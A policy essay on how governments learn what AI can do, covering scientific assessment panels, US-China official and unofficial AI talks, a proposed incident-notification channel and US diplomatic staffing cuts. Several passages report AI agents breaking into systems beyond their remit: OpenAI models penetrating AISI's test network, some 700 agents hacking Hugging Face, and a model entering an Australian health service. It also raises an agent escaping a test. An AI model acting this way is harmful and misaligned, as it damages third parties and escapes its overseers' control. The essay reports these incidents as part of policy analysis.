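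Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations over AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The compromise left the panel independent but without rules of procedure, so its members had to write their own while preparing a report.

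The General Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses of AI, so it can tell a defence ministry about hacking by criminals but not about autonomous weapons. Funding could also limit its work. The panel says it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. American support looks doubtful too, since Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN a month after the panel was created. Although the panel controls nothing, an administration with that view has little reason to promote its findings.

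The safety report is less protected institutionally, because it has no treaty or permanent body behind it and a British government that lost interest could withdraw the staff who help to run it. But its smaller team, under one chair, can settle disagreements quickly and concentrate on the most capable models. A ministry should probably start with the safety report if it wants to know what AI can do now, or with the UN if it wants to know how AI affects its schools and hospitals.

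### Agreeing on research in Singapore

Scientists can also tell governments what they think needs studying. In May 2026 Singapore hosted its second international meeting on AI safety research, and in July the participants published the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific agreement on research priorities, "not a policy document". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and government testing institutes.

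American and Chinese companies can agree on research priorities more easily than on who has the best model. A developer doesn't have to reveal how its own models behave to support work on tests that a model can't recognise as tests. The contributors argue that much safety research is in every country's interest and puts nobody at a competitive disadvantage. Private dialogues among scientists are based on a similar hope.

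The 2025 version of the priorities divided research into three areas: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new version adds making society more resilient, because incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. A government could reasonably conclude that these scientists expect some dangerous uses of AI to happen despite efforts to prevent them, and it could respond by spending more on repairing old software and planning for emergencies.

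The document also gives a few capability estimates, including one that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The range is wide because the gap varies between capabilities. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months for hacking is more useful to a security agency, but the wider range suggests that it may not hold for other capabilities.

China-based researchers lead another annual series of reports through the World Internet Conference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Contributors came from Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as well as from European universities, so foreign governments can learn from the report what some Chinese companies are willing to say about risk.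 They should also allow for the influence of politics on the series. The previous year's report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), criticised export controls and "technological blockades" and argued for a system centred on the UN, which is close to Beijing's position.

The safety report, the UN panel's report and the Singapore Consensus are not fully independent of one another. Bengio has a leading role in all three. Two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also senior advisers to the safety report. The panel cites that report as evidence. A finding that appears in all three therefore gives a government less confirmation than it would if the three were independent.

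### The comparison with climate science

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) observed that both critics and supporters have called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

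| | Role of governments | Time between main reports |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | About a year |
| UN panel on AI | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | A year, with briefs in between |
| Singapore Consensus | Some officials contribute | About a year |
| IPCC | Define questions, review drafts and approve summaries | Six to seven years |

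Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a minister to dismiss a finding as foreign propaganda a year after the country's own delegates accepted it. It also forces officials in each capital to read the text closely, which may be just as valuable. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) recommended involving member states deeply in a UN report on AI because this gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy. AI scientists have no comparable approval process, so the United States could stay out of the 2026 safety report without having to object to a single sentence.

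But approval takes time. If an IPCC-style panel had started work when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, its first full report would be due between late 2028 and late 2029. Such a long cycle suits climate science better than AI, because the physical processes that climate scientists study don't change with each product release. Oweke adds that even the IPCC has found approval increasingly difficult as climate change has become more political.

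If delegates had to approve a report by consensus, they might also weaken or remove the sentences that foreign governments most need. Suppose a draft said that the best Chinese models were six months behind the best American ones. Chinese delegates might think the gap too large, American delegates might think it too small, or either might prefer not to publish a number. They could probably agree that "gaps exist between models", but that wouldn't help a government choose a model.

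The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council try to approve the final report by consensus, but accept a two-thirds majority if necessary. That would stop one country from blocking a finding, though it would still add a round of negotiation. It might be better for governments to approve the questions and methods every few years and let the scientists update the numbers without further approval.

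Strict scientific standards can also cause delay. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that a report limited to peer-reviewed research would leave out the newest information, which companies hold. The UN panel avoided this by citing company documents, including Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Some of its evidence therefore comes from companies with a stake in the matter, which governments already distrust, and readers need to check the references to see which evidence that is.

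### Whether governments acted on the reports

There is no well-documented case of a government changing a decision because of any of these reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was "already shaping debates and informing evidence-based decisions", according to its organisers, but they did not name a decision. In a foreword, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called the 2026 edition an essential tool but gave no example of its use.

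The Delhi summit was a fair test of the report's influence, because Britain planned to showcase the new edition there and an Indian minister had written a foreword to it. The summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, which prompted euro area finance ministers to discuss AI and hacking within weeks. Bengio and colleagues had already reported in February that, in one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The ministers reacted to a particular model they could not get rather than to the survey that had described the same trend.

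The reports may still be useful. An official who had read the February edition would have understood the Mythos announcement faster and asked better questions about it. Such effects are hard to trace because officials seldom record where they learned something. A budget request or the explanatory notes to a new law would be better evidence, if the drafters cited a finding and explained what they would have done without it.

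## Official and unofficial talks between rival states

The United States and China can both read the scientists' reports, but each government most wants to know what the other country's companies have not released. Each can ask in official talks or listen when private experts from the two countries meet. As far as the public record shows, neither method has yet produced much information about what AI can do.

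### Why a rival is harder to inform than an ally

A government that hears about a dangerous new model from a rival has to work out why it is being told, as well as how to defend itself, which is an ally's main concern. Suppose American officials tell Chinese officials that an unreleased American model can break into most company networks. The Americans may mean it as a safety warning, but officials in Beijing could take it as a boast to discourage Chinese developers, a threat to Chinese banks, or a trick to make China slow down. The words would be the same in each case, and in the cheap-talk model, a receiver who thinks the sender's interests are very different from its own learns nothing from words alone.

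In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for a slowdown to improve safety and said that regulation would need American and Chinese cooperation. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. China's leadership and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to give the United States an advantage. Amodei had made that accusation easier by writing that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

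A vague disclosure protects the sender's secrets but does little to reassure the receiver. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say it was atomic. Stalin, whose spies had already reported on the project, showed little reaction and then told his officials to speed up work on a Soviet bomb.

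More detail might be more convincing, but it could also help the rival catch up. A rival can learn from a test score that something is possible, which may be enough to end an argument about where to invest. An explanation of how the developer got that score would help the rival much more. Officials therefore have reason to share results before methods.

Talks are also a way to collect intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because this argument is public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to send careful diplomats rather than engineers who might reveal more.

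### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from science and industry ministries. The choice of Yang suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as part of its relations with the United States at least as much as a technical discussion.

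The agenda covered AI risk and how each country manages it. American officials had said they would not negotiate over export controls. At the meeting they raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its technology industry. Both governments called the talks constructive, but neither reported exchanging test results or forecasts.

The United States and China did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a useful statement of intent, but neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to verify it, and it gave neither country any information about what the other's models could do.

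### The talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Reports differ on whether the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI. The South China Morning Post reported that they agreed to start a new round of talks. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

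US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who oversees economic policy, held the first meeting on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days before the meeting, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The United States had also sent China a demarche on the same subject in April.

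China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators are senior and were already on their eighth round of talks. But treasuries and commerce ministries are not obvious places to find people who test models, although CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. A dispute over tariffs could now also interrupt the talks on AI.

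Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

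The two governments used nearly the same wording, except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese version refers only to AI. Officials will need to make sure they mean the same thing before they have to use the incident channel, because it is for "SI incidents" in one text and "AI incidents" in the other.

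In a speech on 10 November, Bessent came closer than anyone else to proposing an exchange about capabilities. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Testers can explain how they measure hacking ability without revealing any model's score, and their explanations could help the other side trust scores that companies publish later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing practices.

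Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes well beyond the nuclear decisions covered in Lima, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching the system on.

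Neither government appears to have published test results from these meetings or an account of a separate November session between technical experts. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How unofficial talks work

In track 2 talks, a think tank or university in each country usually chooses that country's delegation, and a foundation often pays for the talks. The organisers agree on the topics and try to match the two sides in seniority. They tend to invite scientists, retired officers and former officials who still know people in government. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, who attend in a personal capacity.

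The Chinese government has more influence than the American government over who attends unofficial talks. An American professor can normally attend without asking the government, but most Chinese participants work for institutions under state or party control and need permission to travel. A Chinese expert's remark is therefore more likely to reflect an official position than an American's, which may be only the speaker's own view.

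Participants often meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They still can't disclose classified information or their employers' trade secrets, so an engineer who has seen an unreleased model may have to say less about it than a professor who has only read about it.

After unofficial talks, participants brief officials they know, write memos or, in China, send internal reports to ministries. Some later join the government. The government can dismiss an unpopular suggestion as the view of private citizens or propose a popular one as its own. This deniability lets people try out ideas with little risk, but it also leaves the listener unsure whether an offer has government backing. One way to find out is to ask the other government for a small official step that it would take only if the offer were serious.

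The best example of a transfer from unofficial to official talks comes from nuclear testing. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place instruments for detecting explosions near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Many American officials had doubted that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its soil. The project gave them evidence that it would, which a joint statement could not have done. The access had limits, since the Soviet side later required the scientists to switch off the instruments during its own tests. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in an official experiment.

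### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The first four meetings each produced a public statement.

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Register the most capable models, and spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
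| Beijing, March 2024 | Set "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare for emergencies together, and fund research on checking other countries' safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require developers to show that their systems are safe, and make the red lines specific enough to verify |

These recommendations show officials that respected scientists in the rival country share some of their fears, which is useful if the officials suspect that the fears are propaganda. The recommendations don't assess capabilities, so officials can't learn from them how close any Chinese or American model is to a red line.

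Another Beijing red line was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's Astra models broke into AISI's hardened test network unaided, showing the kind of ability the scientists wanted to rule out. No government had made the red line binding.

Any effect of these meetings on policy is hard to trace. Four months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's central committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Yao is prominent enough in China for officials to have heard the scientists' views, but the party had been regulating AI for years and could easily have reached this decision without them. The 2026 incident channel also resembles the emergency preparations that the Venice group wanted, but Bessent presented it as an American proposal, and nobody has publicly documented a link.

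### The Brookings dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The dialogue was closer to government than the scientists' dialogues and focused on military uses of AI.

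In 2020 Allen and Fu published a pair of essays that discussed putting some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. The group also compiled definitions of AI terms, because participants had found they used the same words differently. Such a list could help governments that can't agree on whether they are discussing AI or "super intelligence".

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the official policy that most closely matches this group's work. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, had joined the American side of the dialogue by then, so the participants had ways to reach officials. But the United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments about their own nuclear weapons in 2022. The dialogue may have made it easier for China to agree, for example by giving Chinese experts time to examine the idea without committing their government, but the public record doesn't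 show whether it did.

The same institutions have since discussed the official talks. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that an incident system would require the two sides only to admit that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Brookings held a discussion in October 2026 about practical ways to run the dialogue.

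Brookings has another series, the Forum for Cooperation on AI, with a similar purpose but different members. Brookings prepared *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) as a briefing for the forum's July meeting. Because the forum began as a place for officials and experts from the United States and friendly governments to coordinate, it is better suited to discussing China than to informing the Chinese government.

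### Exchanging data-centre locations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would locate the world's AI chips and monitor how their owners use them. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The two governments could start with a much smaller step, such as exchanging lists of their large data centres.

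India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites. The exchanges have continued through several crises, although each country reportedly left a site off its first list.

A false list of data centres would be easy to expose if it omitted a huge campus that satellites can photograph. Smaller omissions are harder to find and could still matter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its top speed does roughly 10¹⁵ a second, so

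training time = 4 × 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 10¹⁵) seconds

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to train a model like R1 | Approximate power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 years | 24 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 46 days | 1.5 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 5 days | 15 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 such chips outside monitored sites, and the table shows why they chose a low limit. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary industrial building. R1 is now an old model and the newest ones take far more computing to train, but better training methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even a complete list of data centres would therefore give only a rough idea of what models a country could train.

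Barnett also points out that an honest government may struggle to prove its honesty. It may keep AI chips in military data centres that it won't let foreigners enter, and its rival can't tell whether those sites hold a few chips or many. Listing the military sites would tell a rival where to aim spies or missiles, whereas listing large commercial sites would reveal little because they are already visible.

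### Exchanging updates on internal models

A more ambitious idea is for each government to tell the other, perhaps every few months, what its companies' best unreleased models can do. Each update would be a capability assessment, and a series of them would also help with trajectory assessments. The updates would be very hard to check, because the receiving government wouldn't have the models.

A government that is told what a rival's AI can do could test the claim by setting a challenge. For example, Chinese testers could send the Americans a piece of software with flaws that only the testers know about, and the Americans could return whatever flaws their model found within an hour. A good answer would be strong evidence of ability, since a human team would struggle to do as well in that time, but a poor one would prove little, because the Americans could hold the model back. This method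 suits a government that wants to show strength but not one that wants to reassure its rival.

The answers would reveal something about the model, but a few dozen would be of little use for distillation. The larger risk is strategic. If the update showed that one side was far ahead, the other might spend more to catch up, and if it showed a small gap, the leader might relax its safety testing to stay in front. Companies would also object, since their governments would be giving competitors information that shareholders don't have.

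Kyle Chan of Brookings has said cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that don't expose sensitive details, EconoTimes reports. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices fits that description. It would leave out the test scores, which both governments would most like to see, but they might agree to it.

Scher and colleagues want to use inspections and interviews with researchers to show that a country has stopped certain work. Barnett doubts that these methods could establish that a country has deleted a dangerous model. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a model that needed tens of thousands to train. A government that reported deleting a model would be asking its rival to take its word for it.

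### Notifying each other of incidents

The two governments have adopted only one of these ideas, incident notices. Sending a notice is less demanding than sending a capability update, because it concerns something that has already happened and that the receiver may have noticed. If a Chinese bank were warned that an American AI agent had escaped from a test, it could check the warning against its own network records.

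A useful notice would still have to describe what the agent did, which reveals an ability, and how it got out, which reveals a weakness in somebody's security. An attacker could also send a false notice, calling a deliberate intrusion an accident.

Setting up a channel also changes what silence means. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 50% chance that it is there by accident. They expect Washington to send a prompt warning 60% of the time after an accident, but only 10% of the time as cover for an attack. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the probability of an accident to

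(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

If no warning comes, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

A channel between rival states could make an accident look more like an attack than it would without one, if the American government has not yet heard about the accident from the company responsible. Lim and Kok note that the plan lacks private-sector involvement. When about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, for instance, the American government could not have warned anyone until OpenAI knew what its agents were doing and told the government. For the channel to work well, companies would have to be required to report such incidents within hours.

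The governments haven't said publicly what counts as a serious incident. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that holds health statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States should report a similar intrusion in China. If the threshold for reporting is too low, officials may overlook an important notice among many others, but if it is too high, they will hear nothing until they are already in a crisis. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

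### Whether it is worth talking

Sceptics have a good deal of evidence. After two and a half years of occasional official contact, the two governments have agreed to keep humans in charge of weapons, to talk again and to warn each other of accidents. Neither government learns anything new about the other's models from these agreements. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the talks would do little to reduce competition because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

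Crisis lines between the United States and China also have a poor record. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Supporters reply that contacts may not show their value until a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. The Cold War offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline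 to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. His short message contained no secrets and explained an action that Soviet commanders might otherwise have misread.

An AI incident would be harder to explain to a rival state than a flight of aircraft, because the state explaining it might not yet know what its own system had done. The explanation would be easier if officials on both sides had already met and understood the same technical terms. The unofficial dialogues can prepare people for this even if their statements don't affect policy. They are also cheap, and carry little risk of revealing secrets as long as participants say only what they are allowed to say.

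As sceptics say, these talks have so far been a poor way to learn what a rival's AI can do. Supporters are probably right that the talks could stop an accident from becoming a confrontation, but only if someone competent answers calls on the incident channel. By mid-November, the two governments had not publicly said who would staff it.

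## What is lost when diplomatic staffing shrinks

Ordinary diplomatic messages about AI also need competent people to explain them and answer questions. On 11 July 2025 the US State Department laid off about 1,350 employees, including several of the specialists who could have done this.

### How many people left

FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* puts the layoffs at 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers, who are career diplomats. The officers were all working in the United States at the time, so the layoffs mostly removed people who help embassies from home. For work on AI, that may be worse than losing embassy staff, because few diplomats abroad can answer a technical question without asking someone at home.

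Many more people left in other ways. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that the State Department's workforce fell 13.4% between December 2024 and January 2026, from 31,648 to 27,403. Over that period 6,724 people left and the department hired 2,639, so the July layoffs account for at most a fifth of the departures. Across the government, most people who left retired or resigned. An employer that shrinks this way has little control over whom it loses, and people who understand AI can easily find better-paid work.

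Experienced diplomats left in especially large numbers. *Trust is Gone* (2026), a report by the diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association, estimates that the senior ranks shrank from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026. The State Department laid off more than 200 people in May 2026 while recruiting new diplomats, according to diplo.news. A recruit can take over a senior diplomat's duties immediately but needs years to build the same contacts.

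Britain can't easily make up for these losses. In 2025 Oliver Robbins, then the top civil servant in its foreign ministry, told members of parliament to expect a cut of 15% to 25% in the ministry's workforce. It is unclear how much of the cut would affect people who work on technology.

### The cyber bureau

The State Department's layoffs reduced the team in its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy that worked with individual governments. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) put the loss at about five people, "around half the team". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department had fired five of the team's eight members, including its director, and between nine and 11 people across the bureau. Some accounts say that the layoffs removed nearly all of the team, which overstates the losses given in the original reporting.

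The bureau had 108 positions, according to the GAO's testimony to Congress, *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025). The layoffs therefore cut about a tenth of the bureau but more than half of the team that foreign governments dealt with most directly. Other staff resigned or retired early, as the CyberScoop opinion article *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives* notes.

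The bureau was already having trouble when Love-Grayer testified in April 2025, before the layoffs. It was still hiring, working out which office was responsible for what, and trying to fill gaps in its staff's skills. Its head had told the GAO that competing with private companies for skilled people would be hard.

By March 2025 the bureau had trained more than 250 cyber and digital officers, nearly enough to place one at each of the more than 260 US diplomatic posts. But diplomats change jobs every few years, so the department has to keep training people to maintain that number.

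The GAO thought it was too early to judge whether the bureau was making measurable progress on its strategy, so there is no good baseline for measuring the cuts' effects. A former State Department employee writes in *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted* that diplomats who had taken the bureau's course sent home more reports on their host countries' technology plans. This is encouraging, but the number of reports shows effort rather than accuracy, and the writer openly criticizes the cuts.

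The department also broke up the bureau. It moved the cybersecurity division to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, the strategy and communications staff to the under secretary for economic growth, and many of the internet freedom staff to the under secretary for public diplomacy. The original bureau kept internet governance, technical standards and foreign aid for cybersecurity. It used to report to the deputy secretary of state but now reports to an under secretary. Nextgov/FCW's *Watchdog cites potential improvements for State’s cyber diplomacy office amid agency reorg* (2025) reported that the GAO pointed out the risk of losing this direct line to the department's leaders.

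Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that other governments had liked having a "one-stop shop". A foreign ministry could once have asked one bureau whether an AI model helps hackers, which technical standards apply to it and whether it censors political answers. Now it may need to ask three offices, and an embassy that wants to help has to know which ones.

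The new bureau may restore some of what the old one lost. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists five offices, including one for disruptive technology and one for assessing threats. The bureau's head, Anny Vu, recently ran the American embassy in Beijing, according to The Pulse of NH's *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Her experience there should help with messages about Chinese AI. But the bureau concentrates on threats from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, so it is a less obvious place for an ally to ask about the risks of an American model.

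### The science and AI offices

The US State Department closed its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which had roughly 17 staff. Shortly before the closure, *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the office negotiated and oversaw thousands of scientific agreements and helped to manage a programme that sends government scientists to work in embassies. US agencies must consult the State Department before making an international agreement, and this office reviewed almost all of those that involved science.

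An agreement for CAISI to share test data with a foreign institute would probably have gone through the same office. The United States still made agreements about AI after the office closed, and Kratsios signed those with Japan and South Korea three months later. The greater risk is to small technical agreements that no White House official has time for.

A separate office, under a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, coordinated diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department fired all five of the office's civil servants, though some foreign service officers stayed at first.

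The department told Congress that the cyber bureau would take over the tasks of the envoy, the cooperation office and the science adviser. Staff at the cooperation office, who knew they would lose their jobs, began handing their work to colleagues elsewhere. On the day of the layoffs, they learned that some of those colleagues were also losing their jobs, three of the dismissed officials told FedScoop. The AI specialists the cyber bureau had expected to gain were among those who left.

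### Embassies without ambassadors

The number of vacant ambassadorships has also risen sharply. The 2015 and 2018 figures below come from the Wall Street Journal, as cited by the Daily Beast. The others come from diplo.news, which compares the same point in two presidents' terms.

| Time | Posts without an ambassador | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 of 185 | 6% |
| 2018 | 45 of 188 | 24% |
| About May 2022 | 55 of 188 | 29% |
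| About May 2026 | 106 of 193 | 55% |

By October 2026, the number had dropped to 92, according to AlterNet's *The surreal reality of Trump's diplomats* (2026). At the end of September, the Senate had confirmed ten career diplomats at once, including new ambassadors to Kenya and Malaysia (Hense, *10 Career Diplomats Confirmed to Serve as U.S. Ambassadors*, 2026).

When an embassy has no ambassador, another diplomat runs it. Former officials told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that in many countries this acting head may not get to see senior members of the government. Officials in allied countries have reportedly complained that vacancies make it harder to reach the White House.

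A vacant ambassador's post may do little harm at first when a message about AI is technical, because the best person to receive it is often an engineer in a cyber security agency. The vacancy matters more when the message calls for an expensive decision, because an engineer who believes the warning still has to persuade a minister, and a visit from an ambassador might help.

### What others can do instead

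If an embassy has to warn a health ministry that criminals could use a new AI model to break into hospital networks, somebody has to find the right official, explain the warning, answer questions and report the reaction to Washington. Other channels can do parts of this.

| Task | Cable | AI company | Testing institute | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right official | No | Mostly in large markets | Mostly where there is a similar institute | Can suggest names |
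| Explain the message | Only as far as the drafter planned | Yes, but it has an interest | Yes | Yes, from published sources |
| Answer questions | No | About its own models | About its own tests | Yes, but not for the government |
| Report the reaction | No | Has no duty to | Mainly the technical reaction | Can draft a report |

Finding the right official is the hardest task to hand over. An organisation chart may list a head of information security at the health ministry, but a diplomat who has worked in the country for two years may know that this person has no budget and that the deputy minister's adviser makes the decisions. No cable from Washington contains this information, and an AI tool is unlikely to find it online.

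AI tools are most useful for explaining. The State Department already has a chatbot called StateChat, which runs on an OpenAI model. If a generalist gave a tool like this AISI's report on Zero Energy, it could help them explain in Portuguese what a test network is and why it matters that nobody was defending it. The host official could use another chatbot in the same way. These tools make the loss of technical staff less serious than it would have been five years ago.

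Foreign officials have reason to distrust a chatbot that runs on an American company's model when they ask it whether Chinese models are dangerous. The chatbot also can't decide what the US government is willing to reveal. If the health ministry asks whether American hospitals have suffered such an attack, someone with authority has to decide whether to answer fully, partly or not at all.

Testing institutes could answer many of the technical questions more credibly than a company. But AISI and CAISI exist to test models, and calls with foreign ministries take their staff away from that work. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, lost 14.7% of its workforce over the same period, slightly more than the State Department. GAO does not say how many of those people worked on AI.

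Diplomats can easily overlook reporting how a foreign government reacted to a message, because that government loses nothing at first if they don't, but the sender loses the chance to correct a misunderstanding. If a ministry wrongly concludes that only hospitals using AI are at risk, and no one tells Washington, the next cable will probably repeat the wording that misled the ministry.

### A queue for briefings

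An invented example shows how quickly delays can grow. Suppose 50 governments need a briefing on a new model, and each specialist can give five briefings a week, including preparation. Then with *n* specialists

weeks needed = 50 / (5 × *n*) = 10 / *n*

| Specialists | Time to brief all 50 governments | Governments briefed within three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 week | 50 |
| 8 | 1.25 weeks | 50 |
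| 4 | 2.5 weeks | 50 |
| 3 | 3.3 weeks | 45 |

The cyber bureau's bilateral team had eight people before the layoffs and three after, by Cybersecurity Dive's count, although the team also covered many subjects besides AI.

Important releases can realistically come three weeks apart, which was the gap between Mythos 5.1 and the three models that followed it in September 2026. If three specialists had started briefing governments when Mythos 5.1 came out, five would still have been waiting to hear about it when the next models arrived.

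If a new round of briefings fell due every three weeks, three specialists would fall five briefings further behind with each round. After 30 weeks they would be 50 behind, and the last government in the next round would wait nearly seven weeks. Four specialists could give 60 briefings in three weeks and would have time to spare. Losing one person therefore matters far more to a team of four than to a team of ten, where the loss would add less than a day to the round.

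A department in a hurry would probably brief its closest allies and largest trading partners first. Many of these have technical staff of their own, so the governments that most need an explanation would tend to be briefed last.

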